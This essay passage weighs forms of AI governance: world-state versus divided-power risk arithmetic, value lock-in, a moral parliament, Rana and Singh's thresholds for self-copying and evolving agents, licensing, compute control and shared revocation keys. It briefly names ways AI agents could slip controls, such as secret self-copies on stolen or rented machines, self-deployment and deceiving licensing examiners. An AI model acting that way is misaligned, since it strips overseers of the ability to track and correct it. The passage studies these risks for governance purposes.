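Suppose every government has a 20% chance of becoming a tyranny. A single world state then has a 20% chance of leaving nobody free. If the world is instead divided into five independent states of equal size, the chance that all five become tyrannies is only 0.03%. On average, a fifth of humanity lives under tyranny in both cases, but with five states, the victims may have somewhere to flee and someone to help them.

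Competition can also cause a disaster that spares nobody. If rivalry among the five states carries a 30% risk of such a catastrophe and a world state removes that risk, the chance of a disaster with no way out falls from about 30% to 20%, the remaining risk being worldwide tyranny. If the world state only cuts the risk of catastrophe to 20%, the combined chance of catastrophe or worldwide tyranny rises to 36%. With these invented numbers, the world state is safer only if it gets the risk of catastrophe below 12.5%. Nobody knows the real figures, and people who trust governments will choose very different ones from people who don't.

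Even a well-meaning authority could lock in its mistakes. Hendrycks observes that if advanced AI had arrived in the 1960s, its objectives would have reflected that era's racism, sexism and hostility to gay people, and that today's norms probably have serious flaws too. A repressive regime that controlled advanced AI could use it to watch everyone and make its rule nearly impossible to end.

He suggests reducing the danger of lock-in with a "moral parliament", a simulated assembly in which each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. A theory thought to have a 40% chance of being true would get 40% of the delegates, who would bargain with the rest before voting. This would stop an AI system from pursuing a single doctrine to extremes. But whoever sets the proportions and revises them as opinions change holds much of the power that the parliament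 was meant to spread.

Bostrom answers some of the objections by stressing how varied a singleton could be. It could contain many independent agents with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could elect those who govern it. A good one might preserve different societies in different regions so that people could still learn from each other's successes. These safeguards work while the authority respects them, but a singleton by definition has the power to stop respecting them.

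Even a regulator that could only order a complete halt to AI development in an emergency would hold enormous power, as the research group EleutherAI notes. It suggests that a reliable early warning system could partly replace central control, because information about danger, unlike the power to stop it, can be shared freely. So far it has built only an experimental model of such a system. A warning would also leave developers and governments with the same incentives to race, unless it frightened them enough to stop.

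### Copying, licensing and computing power

An authority with narrower powers could leave most competition alone. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need a measurable way to tell when a system has become able to evolve. They would look for five properties:

- The system can create copies of itself or new instances.
- Changes to its prompts, memory, tools or code persist.
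- Something produces variation, such as rewriting or fine-tuning.
- Rewards, sales or survival select among the variants.
- It can act on its surroundings, for instance through a browser or cloud services.

The agents in the arithmetic market had the three properties in the middle of this list. But they relied on the researchers' program to copy them, and they had no access to anything outside the experiment. Selection still changed them quickly, so these thresholds would identify systems that might escape control but wouldn't cover every harm that competition can cause.

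Rana and Singh would require records of each powerful agent's ancestry and would ban such agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. Each variant would also carry a digital signature that the authorities could revoke. Firms might accept the ban on unsupervised copying fairly readily, since few now make money from agents that rent their own servers. They might be less willing if such agents became profitable.

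A licensing authority would decide which systems developers may sell. Hendrycks cites the FAA as a model and notes that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% over twenty years. Like the EU's power to keep systems off the market, licensing gives developers a financial reason to make their systems safe. The 737 MAX shows how much licensing depends on who checks the product. Control over computing power acts earlier, by limiting who can train or run the largest systems.

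| Authority over | What it decides | What competition still rewards | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Whether agents may reproduce or deploy themselves | Agents that sell well, honest or not | Secret copies on stolen or rented machines |
| Licensing | Which systems may go on sale | Passing the approval process cheaply | Deceiving the examiners or selling from abroad |
| Computing power | Who may use large numbers of advanced chips | Getting more out of each chip | Unregistered chips and more efficient training |
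| Everything | All of the above, and who may challenge it | Influence inside the authority | Capturing the authority |

Narrow powers can still be dangerous. If one office could revoke any agent's signature, a corrupt official or someone who stole the office's key could shut down agents that run hospitals and power grids. Governments could divide the key among five holders and require any three to agree before it could be used. If each holder independently had a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three were would be about 0.9%. If each independently had a 10% chance of refusing to act in a real emergency, the chance that too few would act would also be about 0.9%. But five allied governments might not be independent, and five holders who all relied on the same AI system for advice would not be.
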